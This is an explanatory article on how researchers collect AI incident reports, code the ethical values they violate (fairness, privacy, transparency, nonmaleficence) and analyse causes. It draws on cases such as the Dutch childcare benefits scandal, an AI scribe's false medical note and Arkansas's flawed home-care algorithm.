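# Ethical breaches by deployed AI systems: what case studies say about their causes and the values they violate

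## What an ethical breach is and where the case reports come from

Hospitals, employers, police forces and welfare offices use artificial intelligence (AI) to transcribe, rank, predict and decide, and the people affected sometimes have good reason to complain. An ethical breach by an AI system is conduct by or through the system that violates a value people have a right to see respected, whether or not it causes measurable harm. Most of what researchers know about such breaches comes from case reports: court rulings, official inquiries, audits, lawsuits and many news stories.

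One of those stories concerns an Australian patient, Rebecca Green. At her first appointment with a urologist, Green agreed to the use of an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and writes it up. The resulting record contained a false claim that she was taking psychedelic mushrooms, an illegal drug. Green told the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, that she had agreed without hesitation, partly to avoid being "that annoying patient who takes up more of her time". The ABC published the story in August 2026, and a month later editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such events, filed it as Incident 1695.

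### Breach, malfunction and harm

The scribe was a deployed system, meaning one in real use rather than under test. The company that built it is the developer, and the medical practice that used it with patients is the deployer. An incident is a reported event in which a deployed system caused, or nearly caused, harm. An event that nobody makes public is not an incident in this sense, however much harm it did.

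The "nearly" cases are near misses, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines as events that could have resulted in real-world harm but did not. This definition is loose, since almost any event could have gone worse. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) also require that something outside the system stopped the harm. They count a near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, because the built-in safeguard worked.

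Three invented examples show that an ethical breach can occur without a malfunction and without harm, and that a malfunction can occur without a breach.

Suppose a letting agency installs a program that rejects every applicant who has ever claimed housing benefit. The program works exactly as designed, and it rejects a nurse who claimed benefit for four months ten years ago. The agency has still treated the nurse unfairly, because such a short, old claim is almost no evidence of whether the nurse will pay the rent.

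If a public library's cataloguing software files a book about tulip bulbs under electrical engineering, and a librarian notices while unpacking the box and moves the book, the software has failed but nobody has been wronged. Atherton and McGregor treat chatbots similarly. They usually count a wrong answer that nobody relied on as a product error, not an incident.

In the last example, a café owner installs face-recognition cameras without telling anyone and logs which customers come in and how often. The owner deletes the log after a month. No customer loses money or gets worse service, and a court would find no measurable damage. But the customers could properly expect that buying a coffee would not put their faces in a database, and the owner violated that expectation.

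The amount of harm helps determine how serious a breach was, but not whether one occurred. In Europe, a data protection regulator can penalise unlawful use of personal data without showing that anyone suffered damage. Someone who thinks that only consequences matter, a respectable position in moral philosophy, would disagree and say that the café owner did nothing wrong, or at most ran a small risk that the log would leak.

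### Four values and where they came from

A value is something people think is worth protecting, such as health, and a principle is a rule for protecting it, such as "do not injure patients." Four values come up repeatedly in studies of AI incidents.

Fairness means treating people without unjustified differences between groups or individuals. A difference has to be unjustified to count as unfair, because any system that sorts people will treat some of them differently. Privacy is people's claim that others use their likeness and information about them only in ways they could properly expect or have agreed to. This claim also covers material that people have made public, so using someone's publicly posted holiday photograph to make a fake nude violates their privacy.

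Transparency means telling people that a system is in use, how it works and why it reached a given result. Without it, people often cannot find out whether anyone has violated the other three values in their case. Nonmaleficence is the duty not to harm people or expose them to unjustified risk of harm. Because this includes risk, a driverless car can violate this value without hitting anyone.

The word nonmaleficence and much of the list come from medical ethics. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out four principles for medicine and medical research: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence, beneficence (doing good) and justice. None outranks the others in advance, so when two conflict, a doctor has to weigh them in that particular case.

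AI ethics adopted nonmaleficence under the same name and justice as "justice and fairness". Beauchamp and Childress also include privacy, but they rank it below the four principles, as a rule that those principles support for dealings between professionals and patients. Transparency has no exact equivalent in their work. The closest is informed consent, which requires a doctor to explain a procedure so that the patient can agree to it or refuse. A patient can usually ask the doctor questions, but a loan applicant rejected by a program may have nobody to ask. AI4People, a European expert group, included all four medical principles in its 2018 framework for AI and added a fifth, explicability, which covers how a system works and who is accountable for it.

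That framework was one of many. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, 88 percent of them released after 2016, and grouped their wording under eleven headings. Transparency appeared in 73 of the documents, justice and fairness in 68, nonmaleficence and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Responsibility differs from the other four because it concerns who must answer for a breach, not what the affected person was due.

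The guidelines agree more on vocabulary than on content. No heading appeared in all 84 documents, and Jobin and colleagues found wide differences in what each heading meant. Their heading for justice and fairness covers non-discrimination, diversity, accessibility and the chance to challenge a decision or obtain redress. Under nonmaleficence, they grouped security and precaution with bodily and mental integrity. For transparency, some guidelines recommend that organisations publish source code, while others recommend that they disclose their use of data, the limits of a system or their investments in AI. Private companies mostly proposed technical fixes, while it was mainly data protection offices and non-profit organisations that proposed audits.

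The sample also leans heavily towards rich countries. The United States issued 20 of the documents and the United Kingdom 14, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own. The four values are a reasonable working list with a traceable history, but the sample is too narrow to establish that people everywhere care about them.

### The repositories

Guidelines record what organisations promise, so researchers rely heavily on public collections of incident records, called incident repositories, to learn what actually happened. Three general repositories matter most.

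The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, a small American organisation, and is modelled on the shared list of software vulnerabilities that security specialists use. Anyone may submit a source, such as a news article or a court filing, and editors decide whether it documents a new event or adds to one already on file. In practice, a few people contribute most of the incidents. The database's *About* page credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 for all anonymous submitters combined.

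A record has a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters and links to the underlying reports. It also has fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the parties harmed or nearly harmed, and the systems involved. The developer and deployer are labeled "alleged" because, as Atherton and McGregor stress, the database collects publicly documented allegations and does not adjudicate them. Editors write "reportedly" (as in the title of Green's record) or "allegedly" while the facts rest on a press story or a pending lawsuit, and they state a violation directly once a court or regulator has found one.

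The number of people affected varies widely from one record to another. Green's record concerns a single patient. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists Incident 1585 among that summer's additions. In that incident, an automated moderation system reportedly banned more than 8,000 users of the chat platform Discord over harmless images.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has grown fast. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) put it at just over 750 incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,505 on 17 June 2026. By November, incident numbers on the database's *Large language model developers* page had passed 1,800, though the highest number is slightly above the true total because editors retire duplicates.

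The second repository, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), is larger and, as its name suggests, also includes disputes. It accepts public submissions, and Wang and colleagues counted 2,249 records in it on the same June day. Its fields include the year, country, sector and operator (roughly, the deployer), according to *Why We Need to Know More*, a 2022 comparison of the repositories.

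Wang and colleagues compared the incidents with "agent" in the title, 20 in AIAAIC and 16 in the AIID, and found only six in both collections. The check was small and covered only one kind of incident, but it suggests that both collections are far from complete.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the third, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It does not take submissions yet, though a public submission process is in development. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day supplies clusters of articles about the same event. Language models from OpenAI then label each cluster as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to an incident) or unrelated. If the articles in a cluster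 point to different labels, the cluster gets the most common one. Another model writes the summary and fills in the country, industry, type of harm and people affected. Records also carry tags for "AI principles", such as "Privacy & data governance", which come close to naming the value at stake.

The OECD's *AIM* page listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, more than ten times the AIID's total, but the comparison means little because the two use different criteria. The AIM entries dated 1 December included, as hazards, a former OpenAI researcher's warning that superintelligent AI might one day collapse asset prices and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit. Atherton and McGregor exclude forecasts and speculative scenarios from the AIID's incidents. The AIM's rate of growth is also uncertain, because the OECD puts its daily additions at about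 10 in one place and about 30 in another.

All three draw mainly on what journalists choose to publish, which skews any count of breaches.

### What counts as an incident

The collections differ partly because their definitions do. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions, along with that of a "serious incident" in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI systems. The table shows how each applies to one event, in which Uber's self-driving test cars ran red lights. Paeth and colleagues use this event, Incident 8 in the AIID, to illustrate a near harm.

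| Definition | What must have happened | Uber's red lights |
|---|---|---|
| AIID incident | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, with an AI system implicated | Counts |
| AIAAIC incident | A sudden event that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and causes or could cause harm | Probably counts |
| OECD incident | Actual harm to health, property, communities or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; or a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | Does not count |
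| OECD hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to one of those harms | Counts |
| EU AI Act "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of EU-law obligations protecting fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment | Would not count |

The same red lights count as an incident in one collection and a hazard in another, and a company would not have to report them under the EU wording.

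The EU's narrow wording makes some sense because a serious incident triggers a duty to notify the authorities. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days otherwise. An AIID entry creates no obligations, so its editors can include a wider range of events. The argument for also collecting near misses is that they expose dangerous conditions before anyone gets hurt. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses, but that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

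The definitions that leave out Uber's near miss may be better at covering a breach of privacy that did no damage, so ranking the definitions from broad to narrow isn't enough. The OECD definition lists breaking a law that protects fundamental rights as a harm in itself, so the café owner's secret log plausibly qualifies as an incident even though nobody lost anything. The EU list has a similar clause, the only one of its four without the word "serious". An AIID editor would hesitate longer over the log. The AIID counts interference with civil liberties as harm, but Atherton and McGregor also ask for a documented adverse consequence, and it isn't obvious that a deleted log left one.

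The AIID also excludes breaches when its editors judge that the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Atherton and McGregor therefore leave out a case in which a company's AI programme exposed employees' data through ordinary access controls, and they do not accept an event merely because someone collected data to train a model. The database does not always follow these rules strictly, since Incident 561 is a lawsuit's allegation that OpenAI trained its models on private information without consent. Even so, anyone studying misuse of personal data will need court rulings and the decisions of data protection authorities as well as the repositories. The OECD plans to add both kinds of document to its monitor.

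## How values are identified in a case report

Most incident records describe what a system did, who ran it and who was harmed. They seldom name the value that was violated, so anyone counting breaches of privacy or fairness first has to infer the value from the facts. Researchers call this coding. They assign labels from a fixed or growing list to passages or whole cases, then count the labels.

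### Coding with and without a ready list

In an invented case report, a hotel chain uses a program that scores its cleaners on speed, and managers give the slowest cleaners fewer shifts. Nobody tells the cleaners about the score, and one of them discovers it on an unlocked screen.

A researcher who codes against a ready list starts with labels such as fairness, privacy, transparency and nonmaleficence, and writes a codebook that gives each one a definition, rules for borderline cases and preferably an example. Two people then separately check the hotel report against each label. Transparency clearly applies, because the cleaners did not know about the score. Whether fairness applies depends on facts the report may lack, such as whether the program accounted for room size. After coding every case alone, the two people measure how often they agreed before they discuss their differences and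 settle on final labels.

Agreement between coders is informative only if it is measured before they discuss their labels, because they resolve their disagreements in the discussion. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, two coders labelled a random sample of 150 incidents before discussing them. Their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed.

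Open coding starts without labels. The reader makes notes on the hotel report, such as "secret score" and "lost shifts", and does the same for other reports. The reader then groups similar notes, names the groups and goes back over the early cases with the new names. The reader stops when further reports produce no new groups. The hotel case might be classed as "hidden evaluation" or "unfair evaluation", depending on which other reports were read.

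Using a predefined list of values makes studies easier to compare, but coders cannot record values that are missing from the list. Open coding can capture unexpected values, but the resulting categories often mix values with causes and product types. Many studies combine the two methods.

Some researchers interview people instead of relying on published reports. *Research and Practice of AI Ethics* (Mark Ryan and colleagues, 2021) uses this method in ten case studies of organisations that use AI and large datasets. The researchers compared the concerns they heard with a list of issues from the academic literature, and the two overlapped a good deal. Interviews can reveal problems that the press never reported, though employees have reasons not to tell an outsider about the worst ones.

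### From a failed requirement to a value

Whichever procedure they use, coders have to infer a value from an event, and they often do this without writing down their reasoning. A hierarchy described by the philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel in *Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2013) makes that reasoning easier to record. It has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm is a rule or goal for what people should do, and a design requirement is specific enough to check. The principles in AI guidelines are norms in this sense.

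Van de Poel wrote for designers, who start with a value, derive norms from it, and then turn the norms into design requirements. In his example of housing for laying hens, the value is animal welfare, enough living space is a norm that serves it, and a minimum floor area per hen is a requirement that serves the norm.

Someone reading a case report can identify the value at stake by finding the requirement that failed, asking what it was for, and repeating the question until the answer is something people care about for its own sake. A requirement can serve more than one value. For example, a hospital may have to log who opens each patient's file. The log protects privacy, but it also helps the hospital find out who entered a wrong dose. A reader who learns only that the log was missing can't tell which value was violated.

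### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands has paid parents a childcare allowance since 2005. The benefits department of the Tax and Customs Administration paid it in advance and, in the early years, checked claims only afterwards, sometimes five years later. In 2013, after a Bulgarian gang obtained other benefits with fake addresses, the department began checking more claims before paying. A self-learning risk model, trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications, selected suspicious ones for staff to examine by hand. The department also stopped payments to whole groups of parents at childcare agencies it suspected of fraud, without first investigating the parents individually, and it wrongly accused thousands of parents.

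Two official bodies established most of the facts. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a report by a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, covers ministers and senior officials. The committee's remit excluded blacklists and the use of nationality in risk profiles. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated both and issued fines.

**Nationality in risk selection.** The authority found that the department had used applicants' nationality for an indicator in its risk model from at least March 2016 to October 2018, and to look for organised fraud until at least February 2019. Both uses violated the requirement to leave nationality out. That requirement serves the norm that officials must not treat people as more suspect because of their nationality, which is based on the value of fairness.

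A second coder could write "privacy" and cite the law, because the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, enforces data protection rules. It based its objection on a rule set out in its 2020 investigation report: the department may process nationality only where its public task makes this necessary, and never in a discriminatory way. The authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, referred to both values in a sentence quoted in IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*: "unlawful processing with an algorithm has violated the right to non-discrimination."

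The size of the fines helps a little to distinguish the two values. According to a finance ministry letter to parliament on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's official publications site, the authority first set the fine for each of three violations at the maximum of one penalty category. It then raised two of the fines to the maximum of the next category because the processing was discriminatory. Under the authority's fining rules, those maximums were €750,000 and €1 million, for a total of €2.75 million. The authority therefore treated discrimination as a wrong in addition to unlawful processing, and a coder following the authority would use both labels.

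The violation that drew no surcharge was keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities without a legal basis, which the department did from at least January 2016 to June 2020. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that over 1.4 million people were still registered this way in May 2018. The requirement was to delete the field, the norm was to keep only necessary data, and the value was privacy. Two coders would probably agree on the value, but they might disagree on whether this was a breach by an AI system, since a database field can exist for years without any model using it.

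A related case shows that "unlawful processing" can cover violations of several norms. In 2022 the authority fined the finance ministry €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The European Data Protection Board's *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'* (2022) breaks the fine down. The lack of any statutory basis cost €1 million, and incorrect and obsolete entries cost €750,000. The rest was for an undefined purpose, weak security, late advice from the internal privacy supervisor and keeping the data too long. All six are violations of data protection law, so one coder might put them all under privacy. Another might reasonably put the incorrect entries under nonmaleficence, because a false fraud flag exposes someone to harm. According to DutchNews (2022), the list also covered people outside the childcare affair, so counting all its victims as childcare parents would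 be a mistake.

According to NL Times (2020), parents lost their allowance without learning why. The official evidence for this is weaker: the committee's report mentions that the department sometimes stopped allowances without warning, and it calls the information the Tax Administration provided "extremely limited" without specifying who should have received it. Dutch administrative law requires an authority to give its reasons when it announces a decision. The norm behind this requirement is that people should be able to understand and contest what the state does to them, and the value is transparency.

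A coder using Jobin and colleagues' headings could choose justice and fairness instead, because that heading includes the chance to challenge a decision. A strict coder might also refuse to record a breach of transparency by an AI system, because officials made the decisions and withheld the reasons, and the model only determined whose files they opened.

**Ruinous repayment demands.** If staff found an error, such as an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution, the department could set the allowance for the year at zero and reclaim all of it. Parents it suspected of malice or gross negligence could not get a personal repayment plan and had to pay in 24 equal monthly instalments. For example, a parent who owed €24,000 would have had to pay €1,000 a month. Those who could not pay risked having the state seize their car or force the sale of their home. Many parents ended up in financial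 ruin, and the authorities removed hundreds of children from their parents, as NL Times (2024) reported when a second parliamentary inquiry presented its findings.

In this case there was no requirement that could have failed. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on legislation, recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet left it out, in effect because the department had to process claims mechanically and exceptions would interfere. A coder therefore has to start at the level above requirements, with the norm of proportionality, which says that a penalty should fit what the person did. The committee found the treatment of parents totally disproportionate. The value violated is nonmaleficence, because the damage was severe and the state had no good justification for it.

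Another coder could choose "fairness", because the department treated a parent who made a mistake on a form like a fraudster. But fairness as defined here forbids unjustified differences between people, and treating unlike cases alike fits that definition poorly. The committee mostly wrote about the rule of law, which isn't one of the four listed values. The model may also have had little to do with the harm, because the repayment rule came from legislation and from how officials and courts applied it. The rule would have ruined the same parents if staff had picked their files at random.

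Two coders can therefore accept every official finding and still disagree about which value the scandal violated. A codebook that allows several labels per case removes much of this disagreement, but if coders must pick only one, their choice is nearly arbitrary.

The authority is still supervising the Tax Administration (Belastingdienst). In August 2025 it asked for a plan to test the administration's selection tools against the European rules on automated decisions, according to the administration's memo *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025).

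### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases on which two coders chose the same label. It is misleading for rare labels, because coders who almost never use a label will agree nearly all the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure from the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

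Suppose two coders read ten cases and decide for each whether it involves a breach of privacy. One finds a breach in one case and the other finds none. They agree on nine of the ten cases, so the observed disagreement is 0.1.

The expected disagreement is the chance that two decisions drawn at random from all twenty, without putting the first back, will differ. One decision is "privacy" and nineteen are "not privacy". The chance of drawing "privacy" and then "not privacy" is 1/20 × 19/19, or 0.05, and the chance of the reverse order is 19/20 × 1/19, also 0.05. The expected disagreement is therefore 0.1, the same as the observed disagreement, so alpha is 1 − 0.1/0.1 = 0. This means the coders did no better than chance, even though they agreed on 90 percent of the cases.

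The two coders never agreed that a case was a breach of privacy, so they have given no evidence that they can recognise one. The table compares their result with other ways of coding the same ten cases.

| How the coders mark "privacy" | Cases agreed | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coder marks one case, the other none | 90% | 0.10 | 0 |
| Each marks one case, but not the same one | 80% | 0.19 | −0.06 |
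| Both mark the same single case | 100% | 0.19 | 1 |
| One marks five cases, the other four of those five | 90% | 0.52 | 0.81 |

The top and bottom rows have the same raw agreement but very different alphas. Krippendorff advises relying on labels with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.8. But with so few cases, one different decision can change alpha substantially.

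### An early study of 150 incidents

Wei and Zhou (2022), in *AI Ethics Issues in Real World*, used open coding on 150 incidents from 2010 to 2021, mainly from the AI Incident Database. They started without a list of issues and refined their categories in regular meetings. They identified thirteen application areas, such as autonomous driving, and eight types of ethical issue. The last column of the table adds the nearest of the four values, which Wei and Zhou did not assign.

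| Issue type | Incidents | Alpha | Nearest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate use (bad performance) | 48 | 0.90 | None |
| Racial discrimination | 38 | 1.00 | Fairness |
| Physical safety | 32 | 1.00 | Nonmaleficence |
| Unfair algorithm (evaluation) | 22 | 0.94 | Fairness |
| Gender discrimination | 19 | 0.98 | Fairness |
| Privacy | 12 | 1.00 | Privacy |
| Unethical (illegal) use | 11 | 0.97 | None |
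| Mental health | 4 | 0.86 | Nonmaleficence |

The counts add up to 186 because some incidents have more than one label. Wei and Zhou's percentages are shares of those 186 labels. Bad performance, for example, makes up 25.8 percent of the labels but occurs in 32 percent of the incidents.

The average alpha over all 21 categories was 0.94, which is very high. The exception was AI recruitment, at about 0.44. Recruitment is an application area, not a value, so the low figure doesn't measure how well the coders recognised values. It came from cases in which software decided to dismiss employees, which one coder filed under recruitment and the other under the supervision of workers because the codebook lacked a rule that would have settled the matter.

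Wei and Zhou built the categories together, so their agreement of 0.94 doesn't show that someone who hadn't discussed the labels with them would apply them the same way. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the categories are useful for studying values. The largest one, bad performance, includes Tesla's production robots, which slowed its factory down, and that may not be an ethical breach.

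Transparency is also missing from the eight types, although it is the most common principle in the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues collected. Wei and Zhou write that a lack of transparency causes many incidents. But when teachers complained that software had given them poor ratings in a way they could not understand, Wei and Zhou classified the case as "unfair algorithm". As a result, the table does not show that opaque systems caused problems between 2010 and 2021.

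### What the repositories leave out

Few repositories record values directly, which makes coders' work harder. Knight, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Learning about AI ethics from cases*, examined the record fields of 14 collections, including the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, mostly as they stood in early 2023. Ten had a field for what was at stake, usually a type of harm. Only a casebook from the technology company Fujitsu referred explicitly to ethics or ethical principles. None had a field for conflicts between principles or for differences in how the people involved saw the matter. The study did not include the OECD's incident monitor, which has tags for AI principles.

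The linked news stories contained more information than the fields did. Knight and colleagues took seven cases in which schools or education authorities had used software to evaluate or place teachers, and coded them against an existing list of seven headings. Before reading the cases closely, they recorded that they thought the topic raised all seven. In the case materials, transparency came up in six cases, human autonomy and dignity in five, fairness in four, and privacy in only one.

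Coders who had a heading for transparency used it in nearly every case about evaluating teachers, while Wei and Zhou's categories put a similar complaint under fairness. Neither reading is wrong, since a teacher who gets an inexplicable bad mark may have suffered both breaches, but counts based on the two studies would differ a lot.

### Coding by language model

Reading reports by hand is slow, and the databases are growing quickly, so the AI Incident Tracker, a project of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, uses a language model to code incidents. It now covers about 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tracker's original process. The model read the reports on an incident, wrote a summary, listed the harms, chose a risk domain and subdomain, and labeled the cause. In a separate step, it rated the severity of each type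 of harm. It was given only the list of harms for this step, because commentary in the original articles had led to wrong ratings. The model also wrote a short justification for each label so that people could trace mistakes.

The tracker's labels only partly correspond to values. Its seven risk domains include "discrimination and toxicity" and "privacy and security", while lack of transparency is a subdomain of system safety and failures. Each incident gets a single domain, so the model would have to classify the Dutch scandal under either discrimination or privacy, although the regulator fined the government for both.

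The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) has the latest reliability figures, from a pilot with ten incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research coded the incidents separately, using the same instructions as the model, and then reached a consensus. The pilot measured agreement on ordered ratings with weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Like alpha, it is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the risk level under the EU's AI Act.

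Eight language models then coded the same incidents. Several matched the consensus on severity, domain and cause at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. Four did worse than chance on the EU risk level. After the team rewrote the instructions for that rating, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five classifications. It also gave the same answer in 94 percent of repeated runs, compared with 69 percent for the least consistent model.

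These results are encouraging but weak. With ten incidents, one changed label moves the share of exact matches by ten percentage points, and the team refined the instructions on the same ten incidents it used for the test. The initiative plans a larger study with a separate set of incidents. The comparison also slightly favours the models, because it judges their agreement with the consensus against the reviewers' agreement with each other. Each reviewer helped form the consensus, so each would probably match it better than they matched the other reviewer. Reaching the human level on severity also means little, because the human score was only 0.31.

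The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the tracker's validation differently on two of its pages. The home page, *How is AI harming us?*, states that no systematic validation study is complete. The *Harm Taxonomy* page states that the model agrees with expert consensus about as closely as two experts agree with each other, and says an article is forthcoming. Both statements are consistent with a pilot of ten incidents, but the home page is the better guide to how much to trust the data. Other researchers already use the ratings. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), a statistical study, uses 44,940 of them.

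### Do coders find values or supply them?

One objection is that a case report contains only events and the coder supplies the values. For example, if a journalist reports that a school installed cameras in its corridors, a coder who has been reading about surveillance might code the case as "privacy", while one who has been reading about school shootings might code nothing. Knight and colleagues admit that their own position influenced how they read their cases.

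Researchers usually defend their labels by pointing to published codebooks and measured agreement. They argue that if strangers can apply the definitions and get the same labels, the labels don't depend on one person's judgment alone. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a study of failures in AI systems, comes close to an ideal test of this. Its author gave an engineer at Meta the definitions of six classes and descriptions of 20 incidents, with no examples or discussion. The engineer chose the same class as the author every time, including in four cases that the engineer considered ambiguous. But the classes were technical faults, such as a model inventing facts, and people can more easily agree that a program made up a court ruling than on whom this wronged and how.

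Agreement is lower on less technical labels. Human raters in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) averaged a kappa of 0.56 on incidents involving injuries from automated vehicles and 0.68 on incidents involving chatbots. Two experts reached 0.74 on *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents in the news. But a language model had drafted the labels first, which may have raised their agreement if both experts started from the same draft.

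High agreement also doesn't make a label correct. If a codebook defined every incident involving a woman as gender discrimination, coders could reach an alpha near 1, but their labels would be useless. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies how organisations respond to incidents, a language model agreed with each of two human annotators more than they agreed with each other. The paper cautions that this does not establish that every classification is right. High overall agreement can also hide low agreement on particular categories. The two annotators had substantial agreement overall but only 0.17 on rules about conflicts of interest.

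Agreement scores rule out labels that depend on who is coding, but they can't detect a bias that all the coders share. Publishing the codebook helps more with shared bias, because outsiders can see what is missing from it. The MIT tracker's harm scale originally had ten types of harm, with no separate category for a chatbot driving someone to despair. The initiative has since added psychological harm, harm to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation.

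The teacher evaluations are better evidence against the objection. Knight and colleagues expected all seven of their headings to apply. If they had simply read their expectations into the material, they should have found all seven in every case, but they found privacy only once. The test wasn't blind, since they had looked through the material before writing down their expectations, but the texts clearly limited what they could report.

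When a case has no official finding, the coder has to decide which norm was broken. In the Dutch scandal, a regulator named the norm, found that the department had broken it and called the result discriminatory, so a coder who writes "fairness" is mostly recording the regulator's conclusion. Rebecca Green's story about the AI scribe comes from a news report, not an official finding. A coder could file the false note about psychedelic mushrooms under privacy, because it is wrong information about Green in a medical record, or under nonmaleficence, because a doctor might later rely on it. Other people can check the coder's choice of norm only if the coder writes it down next to the label.

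## What it means to name the cause of a breach

Why a breach happened is a separate question from which value it violated. A newspaper may blame a faulty algorithm while a court blames the company that used it. Both can be right, because people use "cause" to mean different things.

### Faults, contributing causes and responsibility

Arkansas pays for home care for people with disabilities through Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. The state introduced an algorithm that calculated each person's hours of care from a questionnaire, and many people lost hours although their health had not changed since the year before. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that the software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and miscalculated hours for more than 19 percent of people in the programme.

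That error was the immediate technical fault, meaning the defect in the system that produced the wrong result. A contributing cause is a condition that made the breach possible, more likely or more serious. People complained about the cuts, but neither the state agency nor the software's vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the program. Their failure to look earlier was a contributing cause because it left people without care for longer.

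Responsibility concerns who has to answer for the breach. It depends on what people did, what their duties were, and what they could have known. A clerk who correctly typed a patient's answers into the program helped cause the cut in that patient's hours, but nobody would hold the clerk responsible. The agency may have to answer for a programming error that none of its staff made, because it chose to rely on the program.

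Aviation accident investigators are used to looking for several causes at once. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a scheme in which investigators look at four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that led up to it, the supervision, and the organisation's processes. A finding at one level does not rule out findings at the others.

### The counterfactual test

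A condition is usually counted as a cause of a breach if the breach would not have happened without it. In the Dutch childcare scandal, the repayment rule passes this test easily, since without it parents would have owed far less. The risk model, which only influenced whose files staff opened, is harder to judge.

Whether a condition looks like a cause also depends on what one imagines in its place. "Without the algorithm" could mean that Arkansas had nurses decide on hours of care, that it bought a better program, or that it cut everyone's hours equally to save money. The algorithm looks like a cause of a patient's loss in the first two cases, but perhaps not in the third.

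The test fails outright when several causes were each sufficient. Suppose a bank's program rejects a plumber's loan application after confusing the plumber with a bankrupt person of the same name and misplacing a decimal point in the plumber's income. Either mistake alone was enough for a rejection, so correcting only one would not have changed the result. The test therefore implies that neither mistake caused the rejection, even though there was no other reason for it.

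Lawyers have a weaker test for such cases, which the legal scholar Richard Wright named NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that was enough for the result but would not have been enough without it. The confused name and the bank's rule against lending to bankrupt people form one such set, and the wrong income and the bank's minimum income form another, so both mistakes count as causes.

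One drawback of NESS is that it produces a long list of causes, including the bank's reasonable lending rules. It also isn't a guide to repairs. Correcting only one mistake would not have helped the plumber, and a bank that tried this and saw no change might wrongly conclude that the mistake had been harmless.

### Recording technical faults

Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), one of the AI Incident Database's schemes for classifying causes, covers only technical causes. *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023) describes how annotators use it to record what a system was for, how it works and which technical failures led to the harm. Outsiders seldom know exactly what went wrong inside a system, so annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential". According to the database's *GMF* page, a known failure "almost certainly"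 contributed to the incident, and a potential one "probably" did.

Pittaras and McGregor work through an incident in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his Arabic post, "good morning", into Hebrew as "attack them". The system's goal was obvious from news reports, which also mentioned that Facebook used neural networks. To find the likely failures, the annotators looked up similar incidents, such as sexist translations by Google Translate, and drew on what experts know about the weaknesses of translation software. They settled on limited training data and "distributional bias", roughly a skew in that data.

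This is an informed guess, since nobody examined Facebook's model. The method also risks spreading wrong guesses, because annotators use labels on old incidents to choose labels for new ones. GMF covers only technical failures, so it cannot record what the police did. If an officer who reads Arabic had looked at the post first, the arrest would almost certainly not have happened.

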